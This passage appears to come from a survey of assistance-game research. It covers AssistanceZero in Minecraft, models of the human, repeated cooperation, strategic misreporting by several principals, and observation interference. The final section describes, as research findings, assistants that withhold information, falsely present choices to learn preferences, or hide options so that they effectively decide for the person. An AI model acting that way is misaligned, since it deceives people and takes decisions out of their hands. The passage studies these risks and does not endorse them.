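The network learns from games with the human model. After each game, the true blueprint can be used to correct the network's predictions. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalised large departures from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18% in a smaller test. The assistant was no help when it had no memory of past moves.

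They then tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses that were not in the training data and a simulated human that imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

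AssistanceZero did equally well when it skipped the search during the test and used only the network's first output. The search is therefore useful mainly for training the network, and the comparison with PPO does not depend on giving one assistant more computation during the test.

### Choosing a model of the human

An assistant trained against one simulated human may fail with a real one. To find a suitable model of the human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them with an expert player's help. They compared models that maximise reward, models that imitate the recordings, and a combination called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those a person would probably take. The error in the table is cross entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next action of a person building alone.

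| Model of the human | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward maximisers build much faster than people and predict their actions poorly. The imitators predict single actions best, but their small mistakes accumulate, and they end up building more slowly than people. piKL predicts nearly as well as the imitators and builds at a human pace. When the researchers trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tested it with all eight, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the two reward maximisers produced the worst.

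The PPO model is roughly Boltzmann-rational, like the human models in most of the methods described so far. Its poor performance is evidence against using that assumption to simulate a person through a long task. It is weaker evidence against using the assumption to interpret a single push, where the robot needs only the relative probabilities of a few explanations.

In a parallel from work on language models, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants by having them talk to simulated users. Using a larger model as the simulator produced a significantly better assistant when the simulator had learned to imitate real users, but not when it merely played the part of one.

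### Against imitation, and with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained with methods modeled on the early stages of language-model training. The first was trained to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes with the blueprint removed. The second was the same network, trained further to imitate the expert helper. With the piKL human, these two saved about 5 of the 245 actions the human needed alone and built under 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero saved 66 actions and built 26%.

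The expert's recordings covered only nine houses, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap, although the researchers did try 540 combinations of training settings. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the results don't show that assistance games beat the full method that companies use. Raters would have had to score single actions, most of which are steps in some direction, and it is unclear how they would do so.

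In a later study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that the assistant removed a whole set of wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

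This is much better evidence than simulation alone, because the assistant had not encountered these people or houses before. But the experimenters supplied the blueprints, and every house came from the same collection as the training examples. Someone who wants an unusual building, or who changes their mind halfway, would be a harder test.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The simulated human in Minecraft does not learn, but real people adjust to their assistants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which both sides learn over T rounds and receive a reward between 0 and 1 in each round.

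The number of possible policy pairs is huge even in a small game. With ten values of θ, five human actions and five robot responses, there are 5¹⁰ ways to assign a human action to each θ and 5⁵ ways to assign a response to each action, or about 30 billion pairs. The researchers simplify this by choosing only the robot's response to each human action. The human can then pick the best action–response pair for the current θ.

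Suppose a person has two buttons and six equally likely wishes, and the assistant has three possible responses. A satisfies wishes 1, 2, 4 and 5, B satisfies 1, 2 and 3, and C satisfies 4, 5 and 6. Assigning B to the first button satisfies three wishes, but adding B after A satisfies only one more. Adding a response never helps more as the list of assigned responses grows. This property is called *submodularity*, and it makes good approximations possible. Choosing the response that adds most at each step gives A and then B or C, which satisfies five wishes. The best choice is B and C, which satisfies all six.

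Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that copes with a changing θ. They measure its success by the regret

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t,\pi_A^t;\theta_t)$$

which compares the players' total with about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The regret grows at most as T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Since this is slower than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players share a code from the start, the human can spell out a new plan in a string of actions and the assistant can decode it, which spares it the trial and error. The regret then grows only as √T. Ignoring constants, an average shortfall of 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds without the code and 100 with it. The constants increase with the number of actions, so these are optimistic figures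 for anyone waiting for coffee.

Unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 1 − 1/e with regret that grows clearly more slowly than T. RP = NP would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe. The proof uses the button problem. An assistance game with k buttons can reproduce any instance of a known hard problem, which is to choose k sets that together cover as many items as possible. The game is hard even though the buttons have no effect of their own and the players want the same thing.

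These are worst cases in which the human has fewer signals than goals. In the games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve in one round, every goal has its own signal, so this obstacle does not arise.

The guarantee does not apply to the robot in the 2016 game, because that robot never sees the reward, while this assistant sees it after every round. The guarantee also requires that the sequence of goals does not depend on how the players act. If an adversary could choose each goal after studying the players' past play, then with three goals and two signals the players could score at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed pair, no matter how long they practised. People rarely choose their goals to defeat an assistant, but their goals do change in response to what it does.

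### Several people with different goals

Two people sharing the table may disagree about the cup. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that maximises the sum of several people's rewards while each person cares only about their own. The game is no longer fully cooperative, and people have a reason to mislead the robot.

Suppose Anna wants a robot arm to carry a cup at a height of 0.2 and Ben wants 0.4. The arm pools their demonstrations and uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the average demonstrated height. That average is 0.3 when both demonstrate honestly, but Ben can raise it to the 0.4 he wants by demonstrating 0.6. An ordinary computer can find such a misleading demonstration quickly, even for complicated tasks, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent this kind of cheating.

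A better inference algorithm would not solve this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting their wishes under a rule for choosing outcomes, then either one person decides the outcome, only two outcomes are possible, or the rule is a lottery over rules of these two kinds. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters sent it extreme comments, and within a day it was posting racist ones.

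Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third. If the first voter is honest, the result is a three-way tie, which gives them 0.33 on average. They do better by voting for the second option, which then wins and gives them 0.4. Now suppose that each voter also receives the option they personally chose. An honest vote then gives the first voter 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and a false vote gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. The share of possible preferences under which a voter could ever gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth. If people's own work matters enough compared with the robot's, they never gain by lying.

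Honest demonstrations can leave out how strongly each person prefers an option. The robot needs to know this when it acts for several people, although knowing the favourite is enough when it acts for one. If two people slightly prefer option A and a third strongly prefers B, the robot may see two votes for A even though B has the higher total value.

### When the players see different things

The CIRL game assumes that both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* and ask whether a perfectly helpful assistant would ever hide information from a person. They call an action *interfering* if it gives the person less information than another action with the same effects.

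In one example, a person wants to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips, and asks an assistant for a list of available versions. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the other software on the machine. If the list shows four versions and only one is compatible, the person picks correctly a quarter of the time, but if the assistant removes the other three, the person always picks correctly. Removing entries destroys information when considered in isolation, but the short list is more informative than the full one to someone who knows the assistant's policy. Emmons and colleagues prove that some best pair of policies never withholds information when the person's knowledge of the assistant's policy is taken into account. If the assistant can tell the person what it knows, it doesn't need to remove anything.

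Other reasons to interfere are more troubling. An assistant might falsely show someone a choice between two types of computer to learn from their pick which type they prefer. This can be its best response if the person always chooses their favourite from what they see and has no other way to state a preference.

An assistant may also hide details from someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A summary shows only which setting is better, so the person compares an average value of 4 with 0. A full manual also shows how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 earns an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because with the manual they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1. The gain is small and depends on the Boltzmann formula, and Emmons and colleagues did not test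 it on people.

One simulation involved a choice among five products, where the person and the assistant each knew different things about them. Hiding products lowered the reward when the assistant had no knowledge of its own, but became more beneficial as the assistant's knowledge increased. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which effectively made the choice for the person. An assistant that underestimates someone's competence could therefore take decisions away from them while trying to help.

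When the human and the robot both have private observations, the game is also as hard to solve as a general decentralised POMDP again. Finding the best pair of policies is then NEXP-hard, so in the worst case the solving time grows at least exponentially with the size of the game. If the two tell each other everything they see, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP again, which is probably easier. Emmons and colleagues note that this communication takes the person time and effort, and that the two may sometimes misunderstand each other.
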